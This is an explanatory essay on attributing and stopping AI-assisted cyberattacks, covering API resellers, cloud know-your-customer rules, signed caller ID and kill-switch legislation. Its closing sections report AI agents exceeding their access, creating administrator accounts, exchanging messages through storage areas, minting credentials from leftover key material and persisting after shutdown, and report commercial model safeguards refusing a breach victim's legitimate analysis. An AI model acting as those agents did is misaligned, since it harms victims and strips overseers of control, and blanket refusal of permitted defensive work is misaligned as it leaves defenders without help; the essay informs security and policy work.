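On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that cyberattacks using AI had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining ready-made hacking tools with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which software uses a model.

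A reseller might open an account, or steal one, and pass strangers' requests through it. The model provider's records then show an attack under the reseller's name or the theft victim's. The problem is similar when a deployer uses one key for 1,000 instances, except that an illegal reseller has every reason not to keep a customer list. The provider can close the account, but the attacker can buy access elsewhere. If the police find the reseller, its payment records might still lead to the attacker.

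The attackers' tools are noisy, so victims can detect them fairly easily for now. The NCSC also thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Many organisations may do better to spend money on fixing their own weaknesses than on trying to trace each attacker.

### Customer checks by cloud hosts

Banks must verify who their customers are, and governments could require the same of companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers of their services did so too. The companies would have had to collect these customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and report any who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule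 when the administration changed a year later.

Such checks would be most useful against someone running a large stolen model. Few customers want thousands of chips, so a host can look closely at each one. A thief could split the order among several hosts or use a front company, but each extra account would leave more records. A government that had stolen the weights could avoid the checks by using its own data centre.

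The checks would help much less with small models, which can run on a home computer, or with intruders who use other people's accounts. In the Hugging Face case, Modal's customer could have passed any identity check, and the agents would still have used that customer's computer.

Checking everyone would also burden students and hobbyists who rent one machine for an afternoon. A threshold based on the amount of computing would spare most of them, but it would let small criminal operations through.

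### What happened with signed caller ID

American telephone companies have been vouching for their customers for several years. Scammers had long been able to display any number they liked on the recipient's phone, so the industry developed STIR/SHAKEN, a system of signed caller ID. Some carriers were already using it when Congress passed a law in 2019 requiring the FCC, which regulates telephone companies as well as radio equipment, to make it mandatory. Large carriers had to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021.

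When someone makes a phone call, their carrier adds a signed statement with the calling number, the number called, the time and one of three grades. An A means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed that they may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. A C means it knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it likely spam.

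Many calls lose their signature because older telephone equipment cannot pass it on. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found that about 40% of the calls in its sample arrived with a signature in 2024. For the rest, the recipient's carrier could not tell whether the caller was hiding something or the call had passed through old equipment.

The number of automated calls has barely changed. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, including wanted calls such as pharmacy reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over roughly the same period. It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to signatures, because the government also sued telemarketers and phone companies in those years, carriers blocked more calls, and some people may have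 given up complaining.

Many unwanted calls also have valid signatures, some with an A grade. There is no official count, but TransNexus has repeatedly found signed robocalls in its data. A scammer can rent a number legitimately and correctly receive an A, because the grade covers the caller's right to use the number, not the purpose of the call.

Carriers can also be careless with the grades. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic politician's family. The carrier Lingo Telecom had signed calls with an A, although its customer had no right to that number. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

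Investigators traced the calls through records that carriers already keep. An industry group asks the recipient's carrier which company handed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the source. Tracing through gatekeepers this way works even when the signature is missing or false. It works less well if one of the carriers is abroad and doesn't respond.

The FCC also gave carriers a reason to prevent illegal calls. Each carrier must file a plan for doing so, and if the FCC removes a carrier from its list of filers, other carriers must refuse that carrier's traffic. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 carriers at once. Websites could similarly stop accepting the signature of a deployer that signs its agents' requests but keeps ignoring complaints. That would hurt the deployer far more than losing one customer. The deployer might return under another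 name, so websites would also need to be wary of new deployers.

### The cost of refusing unidentified agents

Websites could go further and refuse every agent without a valid ID. But a website first has to know that a visitor is an agent, and some agent products present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. To keep those out, a website would have to demand proof from its human visitors too.

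That would be hard on people with good reasons to be anonymous, such as someone using a shared computer to look for advice about a violent partner. People who use Tor already have this problem. Sheharbano Khattak and colleagues found in 2016 that at least 3.67% of the thousand most popular websites blocked Tor users or gave them a worse service. The websites had reason to do this, because some people use Tor for abuse, and AISI's agent used it too. But a website that blocks Tor also blocks journalists protecting their sources, because it can't tell them from attackers.

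Small developers can make a signing key for free, but it is no use if websites admit only agents approved by a few large companies. A start-up could lose customers while it waited for approval, and the companies that approve agents might sell competing ones.

Refusal can hurt the wrong party, as Hugging Face found while investigating the July break-in. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller access to its models, but such approval helps only companies that have it before an attack.

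Refusing an agent does the least harm where a service already has to know its customers. A bank, for example, has no anonymous customers to exclude when it turns away an agent with no delegation credential. A website that only publishes train times would gain little from requiring a credential, and could instead limit how many requests each visitor makes.

### When the owner cannot stop the agent

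AISI stopped its agents within an hour because it controlled the computers they ran on. OpenAI also controlled its computers, but took much longer to be sure it had stopped everything. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down too.

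Shutting down an agent does not necessarily undo what it has done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how a different OpenAI model found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. This happened even though OpenAI owned both models and the computers.

On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill about stopping AI models rather than tracing them. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. That would help with models running on computers the developer owns or rents.

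If a model's weights were stolen, a fingerprint in the model might prove which company had trained it, but the company could not switch off the thief's copies. Similarly, police who know who owns a drone still need separate authority and equipment to bring it down. The company would have to ask each host to shut down the copies it was running. A host in another country could refuse, and a thief with enough chips would not need a host.
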